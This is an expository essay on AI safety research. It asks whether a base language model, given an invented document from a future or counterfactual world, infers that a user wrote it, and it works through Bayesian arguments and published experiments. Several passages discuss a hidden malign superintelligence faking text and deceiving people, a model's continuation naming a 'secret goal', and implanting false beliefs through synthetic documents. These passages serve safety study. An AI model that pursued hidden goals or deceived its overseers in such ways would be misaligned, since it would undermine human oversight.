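# Can a language-model predictor take a prompt for a real document when it knows that people write prompts?

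## What it means to prompt a predictor with a document from another world

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers collect a huge amount of writing, mostly from the internet, and adjust the model until it assigns high probability to the words that come next in each passage. The result is called a base model. Most people use only chat assistants, which companies make by training a base model further on dialogues. When a user gives a base model the beginning of a document, called the prompt, the model writes a continuation.

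Since about 2022, some AI safety researchers have proposed using such predictors to obtain research that nobody has yet done. The user writes the opening of a document that doesn't exist, such as a research paper from a later decade or from a history in which advanced AI never appeared, and the model predicts the rest. If the prediction is good enough, the user gets the new research. Whether this works depends partly on whether the model infers that the opening comes from a real document or that a person typed it to query a model.

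### From text to the world behind it

To predict text well, a model must learn about more than words. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. In another example, a short story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A sensible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants, though the text so far may state little of this outright.

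In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the fullest statement of the proposal, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) extend this from characters to the world at large. They argue that a powerful language model simulates more of the world than one author at a time, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. A reporter's next paragraph, for example, depends on what happened that day. They expect the simulation to be more detailed for the writer's immediate environment than for distant matters that barely affect the text.

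On their picture the predictor does two things with a prompt. It infers which hidden states of the world would most probably have produced that text, a step they call back inference, and it then predicts what text those states would produce next. With *w* standing for a possible state of the world, including where the text came from, ordinary probability theory gives:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ over *w* of P(*w* | prompt) × P(continuation | *w*, prompt)

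P(*w* | prompt) is proportional to P(*w*) × P(prompt | *w*)

The second line is the inference step. It gives more weight to explanations that were plausible beforehand and to those that would make this particular text likely.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the prompt is "The army crossed the border at dawn." One passage in a thousand comes from a report of a real war and one in a hundred from a novel, and the sentence appears in one war report in 200 but only one passage of fiction in 5,000. Multiplying these frequencies gives weights of 0.000005 for a war report and 0.000002 for a novel. The odds favor a war report by five to two, and roughly two continuations in seven will read like a novel. If half of the war reports containing the sentence begin with a news agency's dateline, but only one in a hundred of the novel passages do, adding a dateline to the prompt raises the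 odds to 125 to one.

These inferences can run backwards in time. Hubinger and colleagues note that if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inferences also depend on what the predictor already knows. A model that knows little about Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, might explain his move away from the San Francisco Bay Area as a wish to go home to family. A model that knows he grew up there would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake. Different models can infer different worlds from the same prompt, and the prompt's writer may not foresee which.

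*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives a far more dramatic example, a prompt that says an asteroid is about to strike and then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast. To write that broadcast well, a predictor has to estimate how society would have changed by then and how long before impact the transmitters would fail.

When a reader of the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper called its claim about back inference extremely strong, one of the authors replied that the hidden states and the back inference were "just conceptual handles" and that the network probably contains no such machinery. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) disagrees more sharply. It accepts that words are noisy, partial observations of a hidden world, but holds that ordinary language models learn only the relations among the observations, and that recovering the hidden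 states is a separate task. That may well be right about physics or long chains of cause and effect, but the puzzle about prompts requires much less inference about the hidden world. A model that separates newspapers from novels by style alone has already inferred something hidden, namely where the text came from.

The picture also assumes that the model has no aims of its own. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) reports that training on prediction alone has so far produced predictors and no agents, even after much scaling. He puts the chance of a catastrophic problem from this stage of training at 1–5%, down from 5–10% about two years earlier.

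### The camera

The word "camera" comes from an earlier problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. The model's predictions can be perfectly accurate and still mislead its owner. In their example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, both the footage and the prediction look the same as if nothing had happened.

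Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea to language, defining a camera as any operation that maps the world to data. A language model's camera is the whole process by which events end up in its training corpus. People write about some events, some of that writing reaches the internet, developers scrape part of it and filter the result, and software splits what remains into tokens, the short fragments of text on which the model operates. A conversation that nobody recorded can influence the predictions, since it may have affected what people did write down, but the user cannot ask to see it unless it could have appeared in some text.

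Film frames arrive in order, but a web corpus mixes documents from different decades, so the predictor also has to estimate each document's date. It may also be unsure when data collection stopped. It may have learned the camera narrowly, as the process that gathered its own training corpus, or broadly, as any source of similar-looking text, and this difference will matter a good deal.

### Conditions are observations

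A condition is something the user makes the predictor take as given, and it must be an observation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) separates the variables an agent can observe directly from latent variables, which it can only infer. Neptune, for example, was latent to astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. A language model observes only text, so everything the text is about stays latent.

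A user who wants the predictor to assume a war can only give it evidence of one, such as a news report. If the report is convincing, a real war becomes the most likely explanation for it, but a film script, a hoax or a military exercise could account for the same words. Hubinger and colleagues call a prompt like this an observation conditional, and contrast it with conditioning on the fact itself, which nobody knows how to do with such a model.

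The natural response is to supply more evidence. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) gives the example of a user who wants a world in which all countries cooperate on AI safety. The user writes the press statements, news articles and research publications that such a world would produce, and finishes with the title of a paper, *Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030*. Each added document can make the intended world a better explanation of the prompt, but somebody could also have made that document up. Developers could attach a web address and a date to every training document, so that a user could ask for a page from a newspaper's own site on a given day, but the label would still be an observation that could be forged or wrong.

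A small experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows both the power and the weakness of such conditions. They gave GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which refers to the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. The model continued with an essay on why no single solution exists, a fair guess at what an article with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front, after the Alignment Research Center, a research group in the field, the model continued with text presented as a full solution. The added words had changed the probable source and therefore the text. As Hubinger and colleagues note, the result was an article that claims to solve the problem, and nothing in it showed whether this was the best solution the model could produce. OpenAI had also trained this model on human feedback, so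 the experiment is weaker evidence about base models than it seems.

An ordinary base model learns from text that mixes reports with facts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting raw sources into two explicitly different kinds of statement. Most ordinary writing would be recorded as someone's claim that *x*, with its source and date. The plain statement *x* would be reserved for measurements, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. A user could then ask about *x* itself. The paper specifies what the conversion must achieve but leaves the algorithm for later work.

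### Why ask for a world without advanced AI

These prompts are meant to obtain useful research, especially on AI safety, by predicting what humans would write. Hubinger and colleagues regard predicting other AI systems as highly unsafe, because those systems may be unsafe. This could go wrong even if the predictor isn't malicious. They compare the predictor to a person trying as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. That person's advice would be unsafe to rely on, even if the person had only ordinary abilities.

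Asking for excellent work makes the trouble worse, because a brilliant research paper becomes evidence of a machine author as machines improve. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was probably played by two great human masters, but in 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. A growing share of the internet's text also comes from AI, whatever its quality. One GPT-3.5 sample, a bland article on the future of AI, ended by stating that an AI writer had written it.

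A user might therefore describe a world in which AI authors are rare. Hubinger and colleagues mention a disaster that destroys the chip factories, a collapse in AI investment, and a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to carry on their work. The predictor only has to assign these events enough probability. They don't have to be desirable, since nobody intends to bring them about.

The most elaborate version is an older one, "Patient Research", from Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). In it, humanity bans research on machine-learning capabilities in 2000, treats any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its economic output on the alignment problem for two thousand years. In 4000, researchers publish a textbook with the solution, and others spend a century checking it. The prompt ends where the textbook's contents should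 begin. A textbook is a good thing to ask for because the predictor can only give us text from such a world, not a treaty in force or a generation of well-trained researchers.

Jermyn's scheme assumes a model with two inputs, a list of observations about the world and the beginning of a text. A base model has only one input, so the history of the ban would have to appear as a paragraph of prose before the textbook, and few real textbooks open that way. Jermyn also concedes that the scheme depends heavily on the model's predictions staying good whatever condition the user imposes.

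### Two example prompts

Two simpler prompts show the difficulty. Both go to a base model whose training cutoff, the date its training data ends, is in 2026.

Prompt A is the opening of a research report dated 2031. It names an institute, gives an abstract announcing a major advance in AI safety, and stops at the first heading. Such an advance by 2031 may be unlikely, but the training data contains nothing from that year, so it doesn't rule the advance out.

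Prompt B is the opening of a journal article dated 2015. Its introduction mentions as common knowledge that governments banned computing research in 1985, then turns to the theory of how people might one day control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Here the training data does conflict with the prompt, because it is full of software manuals, company histories and arguments about phones from the thirty years after the supposed ban. The camera is out of place too, since a world that stopped computing research in 1985 would probably have no web to scrape and no language model to train. Hubinger and colleagues worry in a footnote that a model that takes its own existence into account might alter every alternative past so that it leads to the model's creation.

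A person with the right background could read prompt A or prompt B, go along with the fiction, and write the next page. But the user typed both prompts today, and the training data contains a great deal about people who prompt language models, including what they ask for and why. Should a good predictor explain the texts as parts of a report and an article, or as prompts written by a user?

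## Why an unlikely prompt looks like a prompt

Hubinger and colleagues think the answer depends on how unlikely the text is. They argue briefly that if a text is improbable enough, a predictor may assign a higher probability to somebody having written it to extract a counterfactual prediction than to the events it describes having really happened. They list this among the minor challenges to their proposal. They expect AI companies to have to solve it anyway, since a model that only predicts how a prompt would continue is useless to nearly everyone.

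A predictor can explain its input in at least two ways. The input may be what it claims to be, written in the world it describes (the genuine-document hypothesis), or someone may have written it to query a model (the prompt hypothesis). A predictor trained on recent text has learned that people write prompts. The stranger the content, the less probable it is under the genuine-document hypothesis, because the strange things it describes would have had to happen. Its probability falls very little under the prompt hypothesis, because a person can type anything. Past some degree of strangeness, the prompt hypothesis is therefore the better explanation.

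### Mrs Stewart's cards

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a similar argument in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the textbook chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). He discusses a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards. By chance alone, she would get one in five right, or about 7,420 in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. The report credited her with 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher.

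If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, and telepathy were not extremely improbable beforehand, the probability of telepathy would now be a decimal beginning with over 100 nines. But Jaynes points out that the experimenters may have made mistakes in their records or left out the subject's bad days, the subject may have used a little mirror that they didn't notice, or somebody may have made the whole thing up. He calls all of these "deception". Each could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could, and he considers each of them more probable than telepathy to begin with. A more sensational score therefore makes chance less probable, but it mostly raises the probability of deception, not telepathy. Jaynes credits Laplace with noticing that people who report miracles likewise make their own error or dishonesty more probable.

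For a predictor, the extraordinary document corresponds to telepathy and the user's prompt to deception. Making the announced breakthrough more impressive doesn't make the predictor more likely to treat the document as real, for the same reason that a higher score would not have helped convince people that Mrs Stewart was telepathic.

Jaynes also shows that this reasoning, though sound, can reject things that are true. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, until French scientists studied the fragments of a fall at Laigle in 1803. Jaynes and a colleague also met doubt when they announced a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thinks people would have believed a 50% improvement at once. They won the doubters over by giving away the software, so that anyone could try it on data they chose themselves.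 A base model cannot run any such test, because it has only the prompt, and one person supplied all of it.

### Whether predictors infer sources

An ideal predictor weighs the possible sources of a text because doing so minimizes its prediction error. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a clear example, a model trained only on artificial languages, with a new one for each training sequence. The model sees the tokens but not the language that generates them. The predictor with the lowest error weights each language by how well it explains the tokens so far, then averages the languages' predictions using those weights. As the sequence gets longer, the weight concentrates on the right language. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes the same result for hidden Markov models, processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at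 each step. It also reports that language models form the corresponding probabilities over hidden states as they process a sequence.

Real prompts are much messier. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) says that trained models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but that no theorem shows that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. The argument about prompts only requires the model's predictions to shift with the text's probable origin, as GPT-3.5's did when the heading named a research group, and the arithmetic doesn't have to be exact.

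The assumption that probability falls steadily as content gets stranger is more doubtful. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences that differed by one word. One sentence described something odd but possible, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the other something impossible, such as a brake giving it one. In the hardest comparison, where the impossible word fitted the topic and the possible word did not, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time. Larger models still did this, and smaller ones often did better. The models seem to rely on whether words belong together. If so, a prompt with the right vocabulary might look less strange to a model than it should, which would help the user. But changing one word in a short sentence is a very different test from judging where a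 whole document came from, and many of these models are small and now old.

### Prompt A in numbers

Three kinds of source could have produced prompt A, the opening of a 2031 report that announces a major advance in AI safety: a genuine report, a piece of present-day fiction or a hoax, and a user's prompt. For a source *S* and a text *T*, Bayes' rule gives:

P(*S* | *T*) = P(*S*) × P(*T* | *S*) / Σ over all sources *S′* of P(*S′*) × P(*T* | *S′*)

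The product in the numerator is the joint probability that a text, drawn from everything the predictor might have to continue, comes from this source and reads like this one. A text "reads like this one" if it has the same kind of opening. Requiring the exact wording would shrink all three figures by roughly the same factor, which would cancel out.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one text in 10,000 is a genuine document from after the training cutoff, and that one in 100 million of those opens like prompt A. The joint probability is then 10⁻¹². If one text in 100 is present-day fiction or a hoax, and one in a million of those opens this way, the joint probability is 10⁻⁸. If one text in 100 is a prompt, and one in 100,000 of those opens this way because people interested in AI safety do try such things, it is 10⁻⁷. Dividing each figure by the total gives a probability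 of about 91% for a prompt, about 9% for fiction or a hoax, and less than one in 100,000 for a genuine document.

The user now adds corroborating details: a news article about the advance, a critical reply from a rival group, and a correction to the report's appendix. Such material might come with half of all genuine reports of this kind, but with only one in 1,000 works of fiction or hoaxes and one in ten prompts. The earlier figure for each kind of document is multiplied by the new one.

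| Source | Joint probability, prompt A alone | Share | Joint probability with corroboration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine document | 10⁻¹² | 0.0009% | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.005% |
| Present-day fiction or hoax | 10⁻⁸ | 9% | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1% |
| Prompt | 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 10⁻⁸ | 99.9% |

The details cut the odds of fiction over a genuine document from 10,000:1 to 20:1, but they cut the odds of a prompt over a genuine document only from 100,000:1 to 20,000:1. The prompt hypothesis's share of the total probability therefore rises, because the details have mostly ruled out fiction. Novelists rarely bother to forge a correction to an appendix, but a user who wants a counterfactual prediction has good reason to. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend corroboration in a paper that a later model may well have been trained on.

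Each batch of details multiplies the odds of a genuine document by five, so the user would need eight independent batches to make it the more likely explanation. The batches aren't independent, because someone who has forged one is quite likely to forge another, so the user would need more than eight.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the 91% means little on its own. The 100,000-fold gap matters more, because only very large changes to the assumptions would close it. If the developers filtered the training data so well that only one text in a million was a prompt, the joint probability for a prompt would drop to 10⁻¹¹. Fiction or a hoax would then have 99.9% of the total, so the user still wouldn't get the report from 2031.

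### How slowly the prompt hypothesis falls

Every added detail makes a text less probable under any hypothesis, including the prompt hypothesis, because the text could have contained something else. The argument depends on the probability falling faster under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a dull news item is a million times more likely to be genuine than to be a prompt. Suppose also that each astonishing claim makes the text 100 times less probable if it is genuine, but only two times less probable if it is a prompt. The genuine-document hypothesis's lead then shrinks fiftyfold with each claim. After three claims it still leads by eight to one, and after the fourth the prompt hypothesis leads by about six to one.

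The prompt hypothesis in effect assigns a minimum probability to any text that a person could type, because some user might have wanted to see what would follow it, however bizarre the content. Once the genuine-document hypothesis assigns the text a probability far below this minimum, it has almost no influence on the prediction. Strange content may even be a mild sign of a prompt, since users who want ordinary text don't need to describe another world to get it.

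The floor does not hold for content that people cannot produce. Hubinger and colleagues mention the factorization of RSA-2048, a number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find but can be checked with one multiplication. A text containing the correct factors would be poor evidence that a user wrote it. But the user can't write such a text either, and Hubinger and colleagues add that leaving out the things that are hard to fake could give the prompt away.

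The height of the floor depends on whether the predictor has learned a broad or a narrow camera. A broad camera also covers the inputs that users send to deployed models, and nearly all of those are prompts. In the example, raising the share of prompts from one text in 100 to one in two raises the probability of the prompt hypothesis to 99.8%. A narrow camera covers only what ends up in a training corpus, so prompts matter only to the extent that people publish them, as they do in shared conversations and collections of prompts. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even a model that faithfully predicts the internet may predict that a strange text most likely comes from a database of prompts. A predictor trained only on text from before people began to prompt language models would have almost no floor, though it would still have learned about novels and hoaxes.

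The probability of the genuine-document hypothesis may also stop falling at some point. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model shown extraordinarily good alignment research might infer that unstated parts of the world differ too, for instance that the whole field is further along. Strange claims would then no longer be independent. Suppose a given result has one chance in a billion of appearing in the field as it is, but one in 100 if the field were twenty years ahead, and the predictor gives a field so advanced one chance in a million. The result then has a probability of about one in 100 million. More importantly, a second and third brilliant result in the same text lower the probability only a little further, because the advanced field explains them all. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the probability of the genuine-document hypothesis falls indefinitely.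 But it doesn't show that this probability stays above that of the prompt hypothesis, and the improbability of the advanced field still counts in full against the genuine-document hypothesis.

Some evidence suggests that models find a document more authentic when they believe what it says. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on artificial documents that all treated some false claim as true, then asked the models how synthetic such documents looked. The original model rated most of them as highly synthetic. The trained copies rated documents about their own false claim as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than ordinary web text. Bayes' rule predicts this, since a real document is more likely to report a claim if the claim is true. But the training also made the style of the documents familiar, and the comparison cannot separate the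 two effects.

### An unseen future and a contradicted past

Nothing in the training data contradicts prompt A, but a predictor can only treat the report as genuine if it allows that its camera might record text from 2031. A model that has learned a camera with a strict end date would give this zero probability. Hubinger and colleagues think some allowance is reasonable, because the model is uncertain about when data collection stopped and because developers may well take a model trained on one year's data and train it further on the next year's. In the numbers above, this allowance is the one text in 10,000.

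Prompt B, the 2015 article that takes a 1985 ban on computing research as common knowledge, could be a truthful document from the actual past only if all the later software manuals in the training data were fakes. No sensible model gives that any weight. A confused or dishonest person in the real 2015 could have written the article, which is less absurd, but such a person would know nothing about a world with a ban. Corroborating documents, such as a newspaper report of the ban, a court case about it and a memoir by one of the regulators, don't help, because they all contradict the same manuals.

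So ordinary updating about the actual world never favors the document the user wants, and predicting that document depends on whether the model will instead suppose a different past. The two kinds of reasoning give different answers. If governments *did* ban computing research in 1985, then our libraries are full of forgeries, but if governments *had* banned it, the libraries would hold different books. People switch to the second kind easily, and readers of alternate history do it for pleasure. A predictor has no obvious reason to, because all of its training text, including the alternate histories, was written in a world with one past.

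Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as a way to sample from a counterfactual world in which the given text occurs, though these worlds exist only within the model's expectations and beliefs. If those beliefs rule out a ban, prompting can't sample a world that has one. They also expect a model to look for an interpretation that resolves any contradictions it encounters. For example, a model shown a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics might conclude that the video is an animated film.

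Jermyn, who had earlier proposed the textbook from a world with a two-thousand-year ban, gave up on altered pasts because of this difficulty. In a follow-up from the same year, 2022, he assumed that a model can generalize to futures consistent with its training data but not to counterfactual pasts, so he required every condition to fall after the end of the training data. He worried that a model would rely too heavily on what it had seen. Given a condition that should have prevented the industrial revolution, it might still predict a world with airplanes because airplanes appear so often in the data. His requirement leaves a much smaller choice of worlds. Instead of a ban on the field in 2000, a user might specify that the United States prohibits exports of AI chip designs next year, which would delay dangerous systems by a few years at most. Jermyn ran no experiment to support his assumption,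 but it is sensible on the Bayesian argument, because an unseen future starts with a small probability and a contradicted past with almost none.

A model may still not believe a claim that contradicts nothing it knows, though. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a labeled field of the prompt given to Qwen3-8B, a small open chat model, and counted how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions the unmodified model did so 9% of the time, and when it went along with a fact it almost always named the source. Training the model to absorb such facts raised the rate a great deal, but worked less well for facts dated after the training cutoff, even though the model knew nothing that contradicted them. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model had no prior knowledge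 of the events, so it attributed the facts to the text in front of it. Prompt A has the same weakness, because the prompt is the only evidence for the advance. The experiment bears only loosely on a base model continuing a report, however, because a labeled list of facts invites a chat model to cite it.

### Evidence about the world or about the user

The numbers depend on a distinction, from the study of causes, between observing a value and setting it. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm. If someone pushes the needle down with a finger, the reading is the same, but it is now evidence of the push. Statisticians call the first case an observation and the second an intervention, and write do(*x*) for setting a variable to *x*.

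When a user types the opening of a report from 2031, the text is like the needle under the finger. It shows that the user wants to read about a safety breakthrough, but it has no bearing on whether one will happen. With *w* again standing for a state of the world, a predictor that treats the text as an observation uses P(*w* | text), which favors worlds that would have produced the report. If it treats the text as something a user put there, it should use P(*w* | do(text)), which for everything apart from the user equals P(*w*), its probability for *w* before reading the text. The prompt hypothesis gives the same result by ordinary inference. Once the predictor infers from the content that somebody probably placed the text, the content is no longer evidence about the world in question.

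*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model can go wrong by treating its own choice as evidence. In one example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so the expert's choice is perfect evidence of the prize's location. The model then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It picks at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. If it treats its own choice as another of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked, though the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and correct it by treating the choice as an intervention, so that P(*θ* | do(*a*)) = P(*θ*), where *a* is the choice and *θ* is the location of the prize.

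Ortega and colleagues write about a model's own actions, so their result applies to a user's prompt only by analogy. They treat data from outside the model as ordinary observations, and a prompt comes from outside. Their remark closest to the user's situation is about systems that plan toward a goal by conditioning on the desired outcome and then acting as the model predicts. They object that choosing the goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about the hidden state of its task. A user who begins a prompt by announcing that a problem has been solved is also choosing an outcome and conditioning on it.

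Ortega and colleagues treat the delusion as a fault to remove, while the user of prompt A relies on it. The scheme works best if the predictor takes a planted report at face value and infers a world that would have produced it, and it fails if the predictor reasons correctly about how the report got there.

Current models often take planted text at face value, at least when the text is ordinary. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied models that play customers in experiments. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recounts a case in which changing a product's price from $5 to $8 led the model to treat competitors' prices and past prices as changed too. In real shopping data, prices move together. An experimenter who sets a price at random wants everything else to stay the same, but nothing in the prompt indicated that this was an experiment.

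Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give this a formula and test it across several model families. A simulated person has stated attributes *L*, such as age and sex, and a full set of attributes *X*, most of them unstated. The experimenter applies a treatment *a* and records a response *Y*. A proper randomized trial and a language model then average over different people:

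Randomized trial: Σ over *X* of E[*Y* | *a*, *X*, *L*] × P(*X* | *L*)

Language model: Σ over *X* of E[*Y* | *a*, *X*, *L*] × P(*X* | *a*, *L*)

The two differ only in the last factor. In the trial, the treatment has no influence on who the people are, but the model infers who they are partly from the treatment. If a health coach talks to a simulated 30-year-old man in technical terms, the model may start to simulate a serious athlete.

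To detect such shifts, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people about things that no treatment could change, such as their race. They ran pairs of conversations that differed only in the treatment. In one setting the treatment was a leading statement before a survey question, and in another it was an assistant told to praise or criticize a particular book or film. For most models they used 100 personas with 30 trials each. The answers to these questions differed substantially between the two treatments in most of the combinations they tried. Sampling noise alone would produce some difference, but it would not explain why the estimated treatment effects moved and then settled as Lin and colleagues wrote more of the personas' attributes into the prompt.

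Lin and colleagues remark that writing an attribute into a prompt only approximates conditioning on it. In their survey, adding generic facts about a persona, such as region, income and education, at first made the shift worse for several models, and the reliable improvement came from facts closely tied to the question. They also suspect that models better at inference drift more, because the two weakest models hardly drifted in the film setting. The survey results don't fit this so well, since the smallest model drifted most there.

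In these experiments, models made the back inference that the user of prompt A needs, using text that an experimenter had planted. But the planted text was always something that occurs in ordinary life, so the genuine-document hypothesis never became very unlikely. A change in the market could easily explain a price of $8. If the same product cost $8,000, a joke or a test would be a better explanation than any market change.

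## Whose text the predictor continues

A predictor that attributes its input to a user still has to continue the text. The continuation depends on where the predictor infers the text came from and what happened to the text next.

### Three worlds

Three worlds matter when a predictor continues a text: the world the text describes, the world in which somebody wrote it, and the world in which somebody is running the predictor. In a news story, the first two are the same, apart from the reporter's mistakes. In a novel written in 1950 about life in 2100, they differ. If a user pastes a page of that novel into a language model in 2026, a good continuation is one the novelist could have written in 1950. The spaceship's navigator may well use a slide rule, because the novelist could not imagine a better instrument.

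Marks and colleagues make a similar separation when they discuss the story of Linda and David. To continue the story, a base model has to model its implicit author as well as the two characters.

The user of prompt A wants text written in the world that the prompt describes, a 2031 in which an institute has made a major advance. But the user wrote the prompt and runs the predictor in 2026, and the report's 2031 exists only in the text. The knowledge in a text comes from the world where it is written, so an author today can describe researchers who have made an advance but cannot give them a finding that the author doesn't have. Similarly, scholars in the world of prompt B might have spent thirty years on pure theory while nobody built computers, but someone imitating them today has not done that work.

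### The mixture

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as the product of two draws, first a hidden context and then the words, given that context. The predictor sees only the words, so it has to average over the contexts. Let *x* be the input, *c* a continuation, and *h* an explanation of the input, meaning an account of who wrote it, when, and how it reached the predictor. Then:

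P(*c* | *x*) = Σ over *h* of P(*h* | *x*) × P(*c* | *h*, *x*)

This is the formula for back inference again, with explanations of the text in place of states of the world. P(*h* | *x*) is the weight of an explanation, and for prompt A the weight of a genuine report was tiny. P(*c* | *h*, *x*) is the probability of a continuation if that explanation is right. With the numbers invented earlier for prompt A, about one sample in 110,000 would continue a genuine report from 2031, and a user who drew that many samples would still have to recognize the right one.

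A single sample tends to settle on one explanation, because every token the predictor writes joins the input and changes the weights on the explanations. Suppose the weights start at 91% for a prompt and 9% for fiction, and the predictor writes a sentence in which a minister lays the report on her desk and looks out of the window. If one work of fiction in 100 would continue this way, but only one prompt in 100,000, the weight on fiction jumps to about 99%, and the rest of the sample will almost certainly be a story.

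How the text is chosen also matters. Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, imagines a prompt that is equally likely to open an honest news article or a fictional story, with many plausible articles but only one plausible story. Because the articles split their half of the probability, a model that always gives the most likely text produces the story every time, while a model that samples in proportion to probability produces an article half the time.

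### Continuations of prompts A and B

If prompt A really opened a report from 2031, the predictor would write the report's first section, which is what the user wants. But that section might not help. Treutlein warns that a model conditioned on the alignment problem having been solved may describe worlds in which the problem was easy. A solution from such a world won't work here if the problem is hard in our world, and we hardly need one if it is easy. Prompt B can't be the opening of a real article, because the article would take for granted a ban that never happened.

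Someone writing fiction or a parody today is a much better candidate. Treutlein observes that a date of 2030 in a prompt doesn't distinguish a text written that year from one by a present-day author pretending to live then. A reader of his essay searched the forum LessWrong for posts written as if from the future, and the first result was a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". The reader asked why a model would go far beyond its training data when that data already includes people pretending to be from the future. Treutlein agreed that prompting alone probably wouldn't produce a textbook from the future. Hubinger and colleagues give the example "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would be a serious prompt and also an excellent title for an April Fools' Day post.

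In the later pages of a fictional version of prompt A, the author would probably write confidently about the method's success but vaguely about how it works. Prompt B would continue as alternate history. Its author would know what has happened since 1985, so the theory in it would probably be today's arguments with references to computers removed.

The predictor might also continue the text as if it came from a counterfactual present, a version of today altered just enough to contain the text. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2023 that models mostly did this. They reasoned that a model that has never seen data from the future may assign a higher probability to somebody having somehow solved the alignment problem now than to a document from the future having entered its training data. For prompt A, this would mean a present in which an institute has just made a real advance and, for some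 reason, put the wrong year on its report.

That sounds nearly as good as the genuine report, but Hubinger and colleagues see two drawbacks. The user can only get work that somebody alive now could plausibly do. And the more impressive the work, the stranger the present must be to explain it, until the best explanation may be that a hidden AI did the work and deceived everyone. Prompt B can be explained by a much more ordinary present. One eccentric who believes, or pretends, that governments banned computing is enough to explain the article, without any actual ban. The predictor would then write more of the eccentric's theory.

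When the predictor takes a text for a prompt, several things could come next. The user may not have finished typing, in which case the predictor writes the rest of the prompt. After prompt A's first heading, that could be a made-up news story about the advance or an instruction to write the remaining sections in full. Hubinger and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on the desired condition doesn't avoid this problem, because users still have to ask the tuned model something, and it could extend the question instead of answering it.

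Someone may also have published the prompt in a collection, in which case the most likely next text is another record. Prompt A would end at its first heading, and the predictor would then write a blank line and a different user's request, perhaps for a vegetarian lasagne recipe. Prompt B would not work any better, because the order of records in a collection has little to do with their topics.

Many collections of prompts store a model's answer next to each one, so the text after a prompt could also be the output of some AI system. The systems with the most answers in the training data are mostly older chatbots, and a predictor imitating one would give prompt A a tidy, generic report, even if the predictor itself could write a far better one. People's stories about AI also influence such imitations. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with a remark about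 not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing on AI risk. They consider it extremely implausible that its training after the base-model stage had encouraged that goal.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a more capable AI author. A predictor should give some probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. Such a system could fake any text, so strange content is little evidence against its having written the text. If the predictor puts this probability at one in a million, they argue, any condition less probable than that would tend to produce its best guess at what the superintelligence would write.

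This is a minimum probability like that of the prompt hypothesis, but the argument for it is weaker because it assumes that the superintelligence knows which texts users will supply and arranges for exactly those to appear. Hubinger and colleagues allow in a footnote that the minimum falls in proportion if this is less than certain. For prompt A, users are a much better explanation than a superintelligence, because they certainly exist and type such things. If a user found a way to make the predictor rule out users as the source of the text, the genuine report would become more probable, as the user intended, but so would fiction and the hidden AI.

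### Tests on GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues ran a few informal tests on two versions of GPT-3.5 for their January 2023 paper. The tests are now dated, and they are weak evidence about pure predictors because OpenAI had already tuned both versions to follow instructions and each example in the paper is a single sample.

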